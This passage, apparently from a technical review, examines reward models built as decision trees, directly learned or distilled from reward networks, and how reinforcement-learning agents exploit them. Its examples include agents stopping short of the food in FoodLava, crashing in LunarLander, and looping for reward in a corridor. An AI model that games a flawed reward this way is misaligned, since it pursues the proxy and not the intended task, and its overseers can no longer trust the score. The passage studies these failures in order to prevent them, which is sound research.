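The best evidence that agents exploit leaf edges comes from Bewley and Lecue. These are directly learned trees, so the results bear on distilled ones only by analogy. They used four tasks with episodes of fixed length:

- In Pendulum, the agent swings a pendulum upright and holds it there.
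- In LunarLander, it brings a craft down gently on a landing pad.
- In FoodLava, it steers a dot around two walls in a ten-by-ten maze. The gold reward is 1 per step in a square of "food" in one corner (both coordinates at least 8), −1 per step in a strip of "lava" along one side, and 0 elsewhere.
- In RoboCar, it drives a car past four obstacles to a goal that moves between episodes. The gold reward subtracts a little for distance and for touching an obstacle, and adds 1 per step within a radius of 2 from the goal.

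For each task, Bewley and Lecue trained a pilot agent on the gold reward with soft actor-critic and kept every trajectory from its training. They then collected preferences between pairs of these trajectories. In one version, an oracle program gave 600 labels per task by comparing the gold returns of each pair. In another, 62 survey participants each judged ten pairs per task, which gave 620 labels. Bewley and Lecue estimated that 600 labels would take one person about an hour. They grew a tree of up to 100 leaves and pruned it, then trained five new agents from scratch on the fixed tree and scored them on the gold reward.

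The remaining experiments used no pilot data. The agent trained on the tree while the tree was still being learned, and every ten episodes an oracle or a person compared the agent's latest trajectories. After a set number of episodes, Bewley and Lecue froze the tree and let the agent continue training. They report the outcomes as learning curves and compare them as follows.

| Source of trajectories and labels | Pendulum | LunarLander | FoodLava | RoboCar |
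|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot agent, oracle labels | Same gold return as the pilot | Slightly below the pilot | Slightly below the pilot | Same as the pilot |
| Pilot agent, labels from 62 people | Slightly below the oracle version | Slightly below the oracle version | Failed | Failed |
| The new agent itself, oracle labels | Slightly above the pilot-data version | Slightly below the pilot-data version | Slightly above the pilot-data version | Slightly below the pilot-data version |
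| The new agent itself, labels from one person | Not run | Close to the pilot on the second attempt | Close to the pilot on the second attempt | Not run |

These are good results for so few labels, and training on the trees was stable in every case. The pilot data made the problem easier because they came from a policy trained on the gold reward and already contained good solutions. But the agents that supplied their own trajectories did about as well. Bewley and Lecue didn't train agents on a reward network, so the results show that a small tree can be good enough, but not how it compares with a network.

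The survey participants had ranked the tasks by how hard they were to judge, and this ranking predicted which ones would fail. The survey was also at a disadvantage because all its labels were collected before the first tree was fitted. With the oracle, Bewley and Lecue refitted the tree every 60 labels and used it to choose which pairs to label next.

They also tried other ways of setting the leaf rewards, including solving for all of them at once by least squares. That gave extreme values to leaves that only an unusually good or bad trajectory had visited, sometimes for a single step. An agent would have headed straight for a leaf with an extremely high reward. They chose averaging instead, which keeps every leaf's reward within the range of the per-step scores. A distilled tree has the same protection, since the average of a leaf's network rewards can't exceed the largest of them.

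### Boxes that were too large

A tree with four leaves can reproduce FoodLava's gold reward exactly, using one cut for the lava and two for the food, much as one cut reproduces the altitude penalty in the Chase task of Bewley and colleagues. In the version with pilot data and oracle labels, the learned tree had nine leaves. Each leaf covers a rectangular box of positions, and the boxes roughly matched the maze, with negative rewards over the lava and the highest reward around the food. But the box with the highest reward extended too far vertically, and some of the trained agents stopped just below the food. Since the gold reward drops from 1 to 0 at the food's edge, stopping even slightly short earns nothing.

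The same thing happened when one person labelled the agent's own trajectories. Bewley and Lecue froze the tree after 100 episodes and trained the agent for 300 more. The best box surrounded the food but again extended past its edges. The agent soon earned a high return under the tree. After the freeze, its gold return gradually fell as it learned to go to the box and sometimes stop before the food.

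In LunarLander, the corresponding tree gave a high reward for every step spent close to the ground, whatever the vertical speed. A faster descent therefore earned the reward for more steps, and nothing in the tree offset that gain. The agent kept descending fast as it neared the ground, which is a crash under the gold reward. Most of the gold reward is the change, from one step to the next, in a score that falls as distance from the pad, speed and tilt increase. A landing adds 100 once, and a crash subtracts 100.

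For a second attempt on each task, Bewley and Lecue spread the same number of labels over more of the training. They froze the FoodLava tree after 300 of 400 episodes and the LunarLander tree after 190 of 200. In FoodLava, the best box was much smaller and lay within the food, so the agent reliably entered it. The LunarLander tree rewarded slow descent and penalised falling faster than 0.55 units, and the agent slowed down as it approached the ground. Gold returns nearly matched the pilot's and didn't drop off.

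The evidence for the repair is thin, though, because there was only one run per setting and one of the researchers supplied the labels. The later freeze also left much less time for problems to appear, with 100 episodes of training on the frozen tree in FoodLava instead of 300, and 10 in LunarLander instead of 100. Freezing after 100 episodes wasn't harmful in itself, since the oracle-labelled runs on these two tasks did the same and ended close to the results from pilot data. An early freeze probably does the most damage when the labels are noisy, because the tree then needs longer to find the right edges.

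A box that is too small does much less harm than one that is too large. In one FoodLava run with oracle labels, the best box began at 7.95 horizontally and 8.06 vertically, while the food began at 8 in both directions. The box misses 0.06 of the food vertically, which does no harm because an agent in the box is still within the food's vertical range. An agent could exploit only the horizontal strip of 0.05 that is inside the box but outside the food, and an agent with slightly random movements would rarely stay in such a narrow strip. When two cuts have nearly the same squared error, the better choice is therefore the one that makes the high-reward leaf smaller, although a smaller box is harder for an untrained agent to find.

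### RoboCar and causal confusion

The RoboCar tree learned from survey labels failed for a different reason. Its first two cuts sensibly gave the highest reward within a distance of 1.16 from the goal and a smaller positive reward within 5.84. When the car was further away, the remaining cuts penalised it for leaving a corridor of about 1.65 on either side of its starting line. Inside the corridor, they rewarded it for facing away from the goal, at a bearing of more than about 2.15 radians (123 degrees) to either side.

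Both rules came from patterns in the pilot's trajectories. The car always starts facing right, so goals on the right are easier to reach, and in most successful trajectories the car drove straight ahead and stayed in the corridor. Successful cars also often turned away from the goal to get around an obstacle, while many unsuccessful ones drove straight at the goal and got stuck against an obstacle for many steps. A step where the car was far from the goal and facing it was therefore more likely to come from an unsuccessful trajectory.

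An agent trained on this tree learned within 50 episodes to avoid the two leaves with negative rewards, which limited its exploration. It mostly settled for the moderate rewards in the corridor. It visited the goal increasingly often until about episode 700 of 1,000, then less often. Episodes 950 and 975 both ranked in the top 10% by learned reward, although the car approached the goal in one and drove straight ahead with the goal behind it in the other.

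In FoodLava and LunarLander, moving an edge or adding a cut on a relevant feature could fix the behaviour. Moving the corridor's edges wouldn't fix the RoboCar tree, because staying in the corridor isn't part of the task. This is causal confusion, which calls for different data or labels. Bewley and Lecue suggest rebalancing the trajectories or labelling the agent's own behaviour as it trains. A cut on whether the car is touching an obstacle would have penalised collisions directly. Bewley and Lecue weren't sure why the algorithm didn't make one, but suspected that the participants hadn't penalised collisions consistently.

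Causal confusion can look like a misplaced edge. In FoodLava with survey labels, a large box with a positive reward covered the whole upper third of the maze, so agents solved most of the maze and then had no incentive to go on to the food. Bewley and Lecue attribute this to causal confusion, because most pilot trajectories that reached the upper third also went on to the food. Their method spreads a trajectory's score evenly over its steps, so it couldn't identify the last part of the route as the part that mattered.

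When the tree is a surrogate, the reward network can help to tell these errors apart. If the network gives a much lower reward just inside the leaf's edge than deeper in, the tree has put the edge in the wrong place, and the network's outputs are enough to correct it. If the network also rewards the outer part of the leaf highly, the error came from the network, and moving the edge to match the network more closely would not fix the error. A network trained on the RoboCar survey labels might well have learned to reward the corridor too, and a tree distilled from it would then contain the same rule.

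A distilled tree should place its thresholds more accurately, because it learns from per-step rewards. But where the true reward jumps, a network's reward usually rises gradually. If it rose from 0 to 1 between positions 7 and 9 in FoodLava, a threshold at 8 would be right. If the data contained many more samples from inside the food than from outside it, the network might put the rise at a lower position, and the tree would put its threshold there too.

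### A loop that earns reward

Leaves can also be exploited through movement when the network rewards progress. Suppose an agent moves along a 10-metre corridor, and the network's reward at each step is the distance the agent gains, which is negative if it goes back. In the distillation data, most steps are 0.1 metres, forwards and backwards equally often, and the rest are forward dashes of 0.5 metres. A two-leaf tree separates the small steps from the dashes. It gives 0 for a small step, because the gains and losses average out, and 0.5 for a dash.

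An agent that takes five steps back of 0.1 and one dash forward of 0.5 returns to where it started. The network's rewards for this loop add up to −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, while the tree's add up to 0.5. The tree is wrong by only 0.1 on any small step, and these errors cancel exactly over the data. They no longer cancel when an agent can choose its steps, because it can go back in small steps, which the tree doesn't penalize, and forward only in dashes.

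With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that dashes to the end in 20 steps earns a discounted return of 9.1 from the tree. An agent that stops one dash short of the end and loops there forever earns 15.4. If reaching the end finishes the episode, the best policy for the tree never reaches it unless finishing earns a bonus of more than 7.6.

A larger tree still has loops, but they are smaller. Suppose one leaf gives 0.1 for all forward steps between 0.05 and 0.15 metres, and another gives −0.1 for backward steps of the same sizes. The agent can move forward in three steps of 0.05 and return in one step of 0.15. The four steps earn 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 and leave the agent where it started. Within each leaf, the agent uses a step size whose reward the leaf overestimates.

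Researchers ran into such loops before anyone used tree rewards. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes them in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on reward shaping, and reduces the problem to a few states in a row. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a forward step earns a bonus of 3. A step forward and a step back then earn 2 − 1 = 1 in total, so without discounting, going back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each state, the step back earns −4 and the two steps total −2, the same as with no bonus.

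This is the potential shaping that Jenner and Gleave used to simplify rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell developed the theory in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They also proved a converse, that without further knowledge of the environment, any transformation other than shaping and rescaling may make a suboptimal policy optimal. They traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that lack this form.

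The converse applies to distillation, because a surrogate is the network's reward plus a copying error. Apart from rescaling, the only copying errors safe in every environment are differences in a potential. Without discounting, such errors add up to zero around every loop. In the corridor, the copying error is +0.1 for each small step back and 0 for a dash, so it adds up to 0.5 around the loop. CART fits single steps, so it does nothing to keep the sum of the errors around a loop close to zero.

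Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how much harm such loops do. Their agents had to find a goal in nine-by-nine grid mazes, one with a wall to get past and one with a line of lava, and could see only a small area around themselves. One group received a bonus for each step that brought them closer to the goal in a straight line, and no penalty for moving away. With $\Phi$ as the potential, the total bonus from any loop is

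$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_t \left|\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right|$$

which is above zero for every loop on which the potential changes. Moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares takes six actions, including the turns. Repeating this forever is worth up to about 2.0, which is about as much as reaching the goal.

None of the 20 agents with this bonus learned the task, and nearly all of their final test episodes consisted of loops. Agents that received the same distance signal as a potential difference had final success rates averaging 97% in the maze with a wall and 61% in the one with lava. The bonus was written by hand and isn't a tree, but it has the same flaw as the two-leaf tree in the corridor, because it gives 0 for going back. The experiment shows that ordinary training finds such loops, even in small tasks with a clear goal.

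### Checking the thresholds before training

People can check a tree's thresholds before any agent trains on them. A tree with 23 leaves, like an example in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, has only 22 thresholds. For each high-reward leaf, they can ask how an agent could most easily reach it and whether the agent's behaviour would be acceptable if it stopped there. With a distilled tree, they can also run the reward network on many states from the leaf, especially near its edges, and look for states that the network rates much lower than the tree does. This second check isn't possible for a directly learned tree, because there is no reward network to compare it with.

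Some flaws are probably easier than others to find by reading the tree. Anyone who knows where the food is can see that FoodLava's best box extends beyond it. A rule that rewards a car for facing away from its goal also looks wrong on sight. LunarLander's tree is harder to check because its flaw was a missing test for vertical speed, which a reader would notice only by thinking of the test. Bewley and Lecue diagnosed all of these failures after training, when they could see the agents' trajectories, and they still couldn't explain one of the bearing cuts in the RoboCar tree. Nobody seems to have tested how many such errors people find from the tree alone.

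Reading the tree is least useful for finding loops. The rule "no reward for small steps, 0.5 for a dash forward" seems a reasonable way to reward progress, and its loop appears only when one adds up rewards over a sequence of steps. Any threshold between 0.1 and 0.5 gives the same loop. One check is to collect or invent movements that end where they began and compare the tree's total reward for each with the network's. In a small grid, a program can search for the loop with the highest average reward. In a continuous task, it can only sample loops and may miss one that an agent later finds.

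The other reply is that refitting can move a bad threshold. When the robot from the charging example stops at 2 metres, its new episodes fill the distillation data with states near that edge, where the network's reward is only 0.8. Suppose half of the leaf's samples now lie at the edge and the rest are spread evenly. The best cut within the leaf is then at 1.27 metres, and the robot moves there because the new inner leaf has a higher reward than the outer one. Two more such rounds would bring it to about 0.5 metres. Each round reduces the remaining distance by about a third but adds a leaf, so a tree at its size limit has to merge two leaves elsewhere.

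The directly learned trees behaved somewhat like this. In the FoodLava run whose best box began at 7.95 and 8.06, one update merged four leaves into one. Later updates split a leaf, merged it again and then split it at a different threshold, which gave the final box around the food. Bewley and Lecue also directed their labels towards possible overestimates, mostly by choosing trajectories with a high estimated score plus two standard deviations. A trajectory that a tree rewarded too much was therefore likely to receive labels that lowered its score. A distiller could do something similar by running the network on the trajectories with the highest surrogate return.

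Refitting is less effective against loops. If half of the small steps in the corridor data come from looping agents and half from the original data, three quarters of them are backward. The reward for the small-step leaf then falls from 0 to −0.05, but the loop still earns 0.25. A third leaf that separates small backward steps from small forward ones would end this loop, but the creeping loop with steps of different sizes would still work if step sizes varied within each leaf.

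A more thorough remedy is to distill the potential behind a progress reward instead of the reward itself. If a method like Jenner and Gleave's has separated the potential from the task reward, a second tree can copy the potential, and training can use the change in that tree's value from one step to the next. An agent that crosses from a lower leaf to a higher one then gains reward once and loses it if it returns, so no loop can build up much reward. Discounting leaves a small remainder, at most about 0.06 for a six-action loop in the mazes of Khabibullaev and Dandekar.

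The guarantee assumes a potential that doesn't change over time, as Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, so it doesn't automatically cover a potential tree refitted during training. It also concerns which policy is best rather than what an agent learns. The potential must be zero when an episode ends, so in the lava maze, stepping into lava halfway along the route gave a one-time reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards for dying and for reaching the goal were equal, so dying was never the best policy. But agents with the straight-line potential died in 53% of their early training episodes, compared with 23% for agents without shaping.

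Some agents got stuck in loops even though their shaping had the right form. In the maze with a wall, 3 of 10 agents with the smaller field of view and a potential based on the shortest path never learned the task. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suspected that the cause was the small reward this potential gives at every step away from the goal, so they shifted the potential to turn that reward into a penalty. With the shifted potential, 2 of 10 agents still never learned the task, and they did not determine why.

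## States the distillation data never covered

Leaf edges and loops can mislead an agent even in states that the distillation data cover well. In states the data never reached, no sample constrains the surrogate's reward, so its output there depends on the type of model. The occupancy ratio is infinite for a policy that visits such states, so regret bounds that use the ratio don't limit that policy's regret.

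### What trees, networks and formulas do beyond the data

A tree's reward stops changing past its last cut on a feature. If its highest cut on speed is at 7.5, the leaf above that cut gives the same reward at 8, 30 and 3,000. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) shows that random forests, which average many trees, behave the same way. Outside the training range, a forest returns the value of the nearest group of samples.

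Each leaf's value is an average over samples, so the reward a tree gives an unfamiliar state always lies between the lowest and highest network rewards in its data. However, Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* that constant leaves often make a tree overconfident when inputs differ from the training data.

Each leaf of a small decision tree covers a region that is unbounded in many directions. Bounding the region on every side takes two splits per feature, or 40 splits for a task with 20 features, but each path through a balanced tree of 16 leaves has only four. If the splits leading to a leaf test only whether a robot is within 2 metres of its charging station, the tree gives the full reward to a robot lying on its back there.

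Many reward networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found that the predictions of ReLU networks become nearly linear along directions from the origin almost as soon as inputs leave the training range. Straight lines fitted to these predictions explained more than 99% of their variation. The researchers proved the result for infinitely wide two-layer networks and observed it in experiments with other depths and widths.

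The straight line is correct if the true function is linear and the training data cover every direction from the origin. Networks that Xu and colleagues fitted to linear functions extrapolated badly when some input features were always positive or constant in the training data. Reward data often have gaps like these, for example when a robot has only run forwards.

Other kinds of unit extrapolate differently. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted networks to $x^2$ between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the ReLU network kept roughly the slope it had at the edge, which gives about 27 at $x = 6$, where the true value is 36. A sigmoid network levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, more than twice the largest value in its data. A network of GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU, grew linearly on both sides.

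*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that the predictions of large networks often approach a constant instead as inputs move away from the training data, and that this constant is often close to the best prediction one could make without seeing the input. Rocha and colleagues reconcile this with their own result by limiting the straight-line claim to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization layers. A reward network that takes a short list of positions and speeds is closer to that case than one that takes images. For a network trained on comparisons, the constant is also hard to predict because the zero point of its rewards is arbitrary.

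A formula extrapolates correctly if the search has found the true form. In *On the Existence of Logarithmic Terms in the Drag Coefficient* (2020), symbolic regression followed the peaks and valleys of $\sin(x)$ from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, beyond the range of its data, while a neural network stayed flat at 0 on one side and at 1 on the other. But the search had found a polynomial that resembles the sine, and polynomials grow without limit. For example, $x - x^3/6 + x^5/120$ approximates $\sin(x)$ well near zero, but is off by 0.5 at $\pi$ and gives 677 at $x = 10$.

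Formulas can also divide by something that is never close to zero in the data. Suppose the distillation data contain distances of 1 to 10 metres, and the search returns $1/\text{dist}$. An agent a millimetre from its target then gets a reward of 1,000 per step, and at a distance of zero the reward is undefined.

### A worked example

Suppose a car's gold reward equals its speed $x$ up to 10 and $20 - x$ above that. The comparisons used to train the reward network and the distillation data both cover only speeds from 0 to 10, and the network has learned the reward exactly in that range. Researchers distil the network into the formula $0.9x + 0.01x^2$ and into a tree with cuts at 2.5, 5 and 7.5.

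| Speed | Gold reward | Network | Formula | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 5.76 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8.75 |
| 15 | 5 | about 15 | 15.75 | 8.75 |
| 30 | −10 | about 30 | 36 | 8.75 |

The formula has a lower fidelity error than the tree on the distillation data, averaging 0.17 against about 0.6. Beyond that data, the tree's reward is more accurate than the formula's. At speed 30, the tree's reward is 18.75 too high, the network's is 40 too high and the formula's is 46 too high.

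If the car can reach a speed of 30, an agent trained on the network or the formula will drive at 30 and lose 10 points of gold reward at every step. An agent trained on the tree gains nothing from going faster than 7.5. If acceleration is penalized even slightly, that agent settles at that speed and earns a gold reward of 7.5.

But the tree gives no warning when a state lies outside the distillation data. Suppose another leaf gives a bonus for reaching a checkpoint. Driving at 30 gets the car there sooner, and the tree still gives 8.75 per step on the way, so the agent drives at 30.

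This gold reward consists of two straight pieces, so a ReLU network could represent it exactly. The network goes wrong because the bend is at the edge of its training data. Rocha and colleagues separate two requirements, that the model can represent the true function and that every bend lies inside the training data. Their example is a network that could represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth but was trained on only three.

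### How a new agent reaches uncovered states

A new agent first leaves the distillation data because it is unskilled. Data from a well-trained driver might contain only speeds from 6 to 10. A tree with four leaves of equal width would then give 6.5 to every speed below 7. An untrained car would get 6.5 per step for standing still, and its reward wouldn't improve until it passed 7. The network extrapolates in a straight line, which is correct at this end, so it gives 0 for standing still and more for each increase in speed. The tree's flat outer leaf is worse here than the network's extrapolation because the agent needs a reward that rises with speed to learn from.

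Later in training, the agent leaves the data because it has become good at earning the training reward, as the spinning arm did in the Reacher task of Tien and colleagues. Noisy labels, from simulated people who sometimes chose the worse trajectory, made such departures worse. Measured by EPIC distance, rewards learned from noisy labels were closer to the gold reward than rewards learned from perfect labels on the reward-learning states, but further from it on the states that agents visited in training. Some networks trained on noisy labels predicted unseen comparisons at least as accurately as those trained on perfect labels, yet produced far worse agents.

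The problem can occur even with a perfect teacher. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* fitted reward networks by regression to the environment's true reward on transitions from an expert policy, a setup close to distilling a flawless network. A reward learned this way in a simple gridworld could have led an agent in a changed environment to an object that destroys the goal, for a true return of zero. The fitted model was itself a neural network, so the failure came from narrow data rather than simplification.

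### New agents on frozen rewards

In HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues found that training the original agent for longer made new agents trained on the frozen reward perform worse. They varied the original agent's training from 1 million to 8 million steps, always with 2,000 comparisons, and trained five new agents on each of ten frozen rewards per setting. In an example run of 1 million steps, the compared clips ranged much more evenly from bad to good behaviour than in one of 8 million.

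The gold reward in HalfCheetah is nearly linear in the network's inputs, which should be the best case for a ReLU network's extrapolation. The failures suggest that the data did not cover every direction, which good extrapolation also requires.

McKinney and colleagues also built a gridworld of 20 by 20 cells, divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The gold reward favours staying in the inside room, so the original agents rarely visited the outside one. The reward networks sometimes wrongly gave outside cells high rewards. The researchers computed a near-optimal policy for the frozen reward in each of 20 runs. With a single reward network, some of the new policies did much better than the original agents, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. When the reward was the average of five networks, every new policy did at least as well as the original agent,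 because the false rewards differed between networks and averaging reduced them.

A tree that tests the cell's coordinates and copies a single network only on inside cells would probably have avoided the false rewards too. It would have given the outside room the reward of some inside leaf, which can't exceed the highest inside reward. A tree fitted on all the cells would have copied any false reward that filled a large enough region. Broad distillation data therefore help only where the network had training labels, because elsewhere the tree learns the network's guesses.

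The failure did not occur in a smaller grid of 10 by 10 cells. There, more training of the original agent moved the learned reward further from the gold reward, as measured by EPIC, but did not harm the new agents. *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models* (2023) also trained new agents from scratch on a learned reward, in a maze task. These agents reached 74% of the reward of agents trained on the true reward, while a random policy got close to zero. This shows that a new agent can learn most of a task from a reward learned from data, but the result came from a single environment, and the reward was not a small model.

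### Refitting on the states the agent visits

When researchers distil policies, they usually use DAgger (dataset aggregation) to cover states missing from the data. They fit a student policy to the expert's actions, let the student act, record what the expert would do in the states the student visited, add those actions to the data and fit again. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) distilled trained networks into roughly 40,000 small policies, including trees and linear functions. On classic control tasks and simulated robots, DAgger gave better students than training only on states the expert visited. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used DAgger to fit a tree that explains an agent's behaviour, because a student's mistakes otherwise build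 up as it drifts away from the expert's states.

Both studies copied policies. A reward surrogate can be refitted during training by the same procedure, with the reward network in place of the expert. But DAgger assumes that the expert is reliable in every state the student visits, and a reward network is reliable only near its labeled training data.

In the car example, refitting would make the tree worse. If the agent drives at 30 to reach the checkpoint, the network gives those steps a reward of about 30, and CART makes a new leaf for them. Before the refit, the agent went fast only because of the checkpoint. Afterwards, the tree includes an error it had left out, which gives the agent a much stronger reason to go fast.

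If people had compared clips at speeds up to 20, the network would have learned the bend and would give about −10 at speed 30, so the refitted tree would penalise the fast driving. It is therefore worth checking, before refitting, whether the agent's new states lie within the range of the original comparison clips.

Experiments on rewards support refitting with new labels, including the runs in which Bewley and Lecue's agents supplied their own trajectories. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* starts from a human-written reward, trains an agent on it and collects preferences between that agent's trajectories and those of a reference policy. It then uses these preferences to learn a correction to add to the reward. When the reward ranked two trajectories wrongly, the method favors lowering the reward of the worse one over raising the reward of the better one,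 which suits errors caused by overestimates. On a set of tasks designed to provoke reward hacking, it needed far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch.

One could start the same method from a distilled tree instead of a handwritten reward. But the correction is a neural network, so the agent's objective would no longer be fully readable unless someone distilled the corrected reward again.

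Some methods deliberately send the agent into uncertain states. *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains several reward networks and gives the agent a bonus where they disagree, so that people can judge behaviour there. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (2025) also adds a bonus for disagreement and retrains the networks on new preferences. The bonus makes sense only while labels keep arriving, because with a frozen network it would send the agent to the states where the reward is least reliable.

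### Clipping

Clipping limits a reward to the range it had in the distillation data. In the car example, the network and the formula would both give 10 at speed 30, instead of 30 and 36 respectively. An agent would no longer gain reward by going faster than 10, but it would not lose any either, and the reward would still be 20 too high. Clipping also keeps $1/\text{dist}$ from rising above 1, its value at the smallest distance in the data. Division by exactly zero still needs a separate rule.

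A hard tree with constant leaves needs no clipping. Some regression trees instead fit a straight line within each leaf, so the reward could keep rising there and agents would not stop at the leaf's edge. But the car's last leaf would then predict a reward of 30 at speed 30, as the network does. Andonovikj and colleagues warn that linear leaves can extrapolate aggressively and with unjustified confidence, especially when they contain few samples.

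Sigmoid units do not replace clipping, since the sigmoid network of Rocha and colleagues levelled off far above its data. If the upper limit for clipping is the highest value in the distillation data, a single false spike of 100 would raise it to 100. Setting the limit at, say, the 99th percentile avoids this. The case for clipping a learned reward here rests on arithmetic rather than experiments.

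### Penalties for leaving the data

To make uncovered states unattractive, the reward has to fall there, which requires a test for whether a state is covered. Andonovikj and colleagues attach such a test to each leaf of a tree. They compute the distance $d$ from a new input to the centre of the leaf's training samples, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations between features. A weight then switches smoothly from 0 inside the covered region to 1 outside it:

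$$w = \sigma\left(\frac{d - \tau}{T}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is the distance at which the switch happens and $T$ sets how gradual it is. As $w$ rises, their method shifts from the leaf's constant to a more flexible model. The method improved predictions outside the training range on regression benchmarks, none of which involved predicting rewards.

A reward tree could instead give a low reward to states far from the data in their leaf. Suppose the car's last leaf contains speeds spread evenly from 7.5 to 10, with a mean of 8.75 and a standard deviation of 0.72. With $\tau = 3$, $T = 0.2$ and a low reward of 0, the reward stays at about 8.7 up to speed 10, falls to half that at 10.9 and is close to 0 by 12. At speed 30, the car is 29 standard deviations from the leaf's mean, and its reward is effectively 0.

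This test adds a mean and a set of spreads to every leaf, which a person has to read along with the cuts. It also can't work on a leaf with a single sample, which has no spread. It gives a new agent limited help. In the tree fitted to speeds from 6 to 10, the stationary car would get 0 instead of 6.5, but its reward would still stay flat until the car reached a speed of about 5.6.

Experiments with penalties on learned rewards have had mixed results. Laidlaw and colleagues got more gold reward by penalising changes in occupancy. Tien and colleagues penalised KL divergence from the training data, which they estimated with a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish familiar behaviour from unfamiliar. Their agents did even worse than without the penalty. Tien and colleagues think this happened because the discriminator gave the agent another learned quantity to exploit. A fixed distance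 formula might be harder to exploit, but that is a guess. For language models, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* notes that a penalty on moving away from the starting model can produce good policies when that model is good enough.

Disagreement between models is another possible test for uncovered states. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives less weight to rewards where several value estimates disagree or where simulated annotators give different scores. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% in gridworlds and was also tried on simulated robots. The annotators were programs that scored states and actions directly, so the experiments don't show how the method would handle the errors of a network trained on comparisons. Any method that scales uncertain rewards towards zero also makes uncertain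 states more attractive if the ordinary rewards are negative.

The car example violates Singha's assumption that errors are large only where uncertainty is large. Five ReLU networks trained on speeds from 0 to 10 would all extrapolate with a slope close to 1 and predict similar rewards of about 30 at speed 30. Rocha and colleagues found such false confidence in ensembles of deep networks far from the training data. Averaging five networks worked in the two-room grid because each cell was a separate input with no trend to extrapolate, so the networks' errors in unvisited cells were largely unrelated.

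### Paying the lower of two rewards

Anyone who distilled a network can also train the agent on whichever reward is lower at each step, the surrogate's or the network's:

$$R_{\min}(s,a) = \min\big(R_S(s,a),\, R_N(s,a)\big)$$

$R_{\min}$ is never above either reward, so a policy's return under it is a lower bound on its return under the network and under the surrogate. An agent can no longer gain from an overestimate that only one of them makes.

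Agents do better under the lower reward in several of the earlier invented examples. In the pair of examples with states A, B and C, the agent trained on one network and the agent trained on the other network's tree both settled in the worthless state C. Under the lower reward, C gives 0.514 in one example and 0.1 in the other, while A stays close to 0.9, so both agents choose A. The robot that stopped 2 metres from its charging station would get 0.8 there and 0.9 at 1 metre, so it would move to 1 metre but no closer. In the corridor, each small step back would lose the agent 0.1, as it does under the network, and the loop would earn nothing. In general, the lower reward around any loop adds up to no more than the network's reward, so if the network has no profitable loop, the lower reward has none either.

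Taking the lower of two rewards fails where both are too high. At speed 30, the lower of 8.75 and 30 is 8.75, and the car with a checkpoint to reach still drives too fast. Combining the formula with the network still gives a reward of 30. Taking the lower reward also keeps every underestimate, so the agent can miss good states that either model undervalues.

It also makes the agent's objective harder to interpret, because a neural network affects the reward again. But the network can only lower the reward, so the tree still sets an upper limit. If a leaf gives 0.2, no state in it can earn the agent more than 0.2 per step, whatever the network outputs. The tree therefore still shows which behaviour can't earn a high reward, though it no longer shows exactly what the agent earns.

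## Tree rewards against reward networks: measured returns

A direct test of distillation would fit a tree to a reward network, train one new agent on the tree and another on the frozen network, and score both agents on the gold reward. In *Explaining Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes* (2019), Jacob Russell and Eugene Santos fitted a tree to a reward network to study which features the reward depends on. Bewley and colleagues class that work with methods for explaining an existing reward, which doesn't require training a new agent.

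The nearest measurements compare reward networks with trees trained directly on the same kind of preference labels. Bewley and colleagues made this comparison on simulated aircraft, and Kalra and Brown made it on a balancing task, gridworlds built from images and two Atari games. The results show how much gold return an agent loses when its reward is limited to a tree with roughly 4 to 20 leaves, although these trees are not surrogates.

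### Three aircraft tasks

In the aircraft tasks, the agent flies one jet in relation to another, setting its own jet's pitch, roll, yaw and thrust about once a second. In Follow, the second jet flies straight in the direction opposite to the agent's initial one, and the agent has to turn and join it. In Chase, the second jet turns at random, and the agent should keep it in view at a distance of 20 without dropping below an altitude of 50. In Land, the second jet only marks the ideal landing position on a runway. An episode lasts 20 steps, or up to 25 in Land.

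Bewley and colleagues described each step by 30 features, such as distance, roll angle and closing speed, which they chose with aerospace engineers. Each gold reward uses only some of these features, so the reward models had all the necessary inputs but had to learn which ones mattered. A program labelled each pair of trajectories by always choosing the one with more gold reward. After each episode, it compared the agent's new trajectory with about five earlier ones, and the reward model learned from all the comparisons so far.

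In one version of the experiment, the reward model was a tree, regrown after every episode. In another, it was a network with three layers of 256 units. Everything else stayed the same, including the planning agent, the 200 episodes, the 1,000 comparisons and the ten repeats.

They scored the results by the oracle regret ratio, "oracle" being their name for the gold reward:

$$\text{regret ratio} = \frac{J_{\text{gold}} - J_{\text{learned}}}{J_{\text{gold}} - J_{\text{random}}}$$

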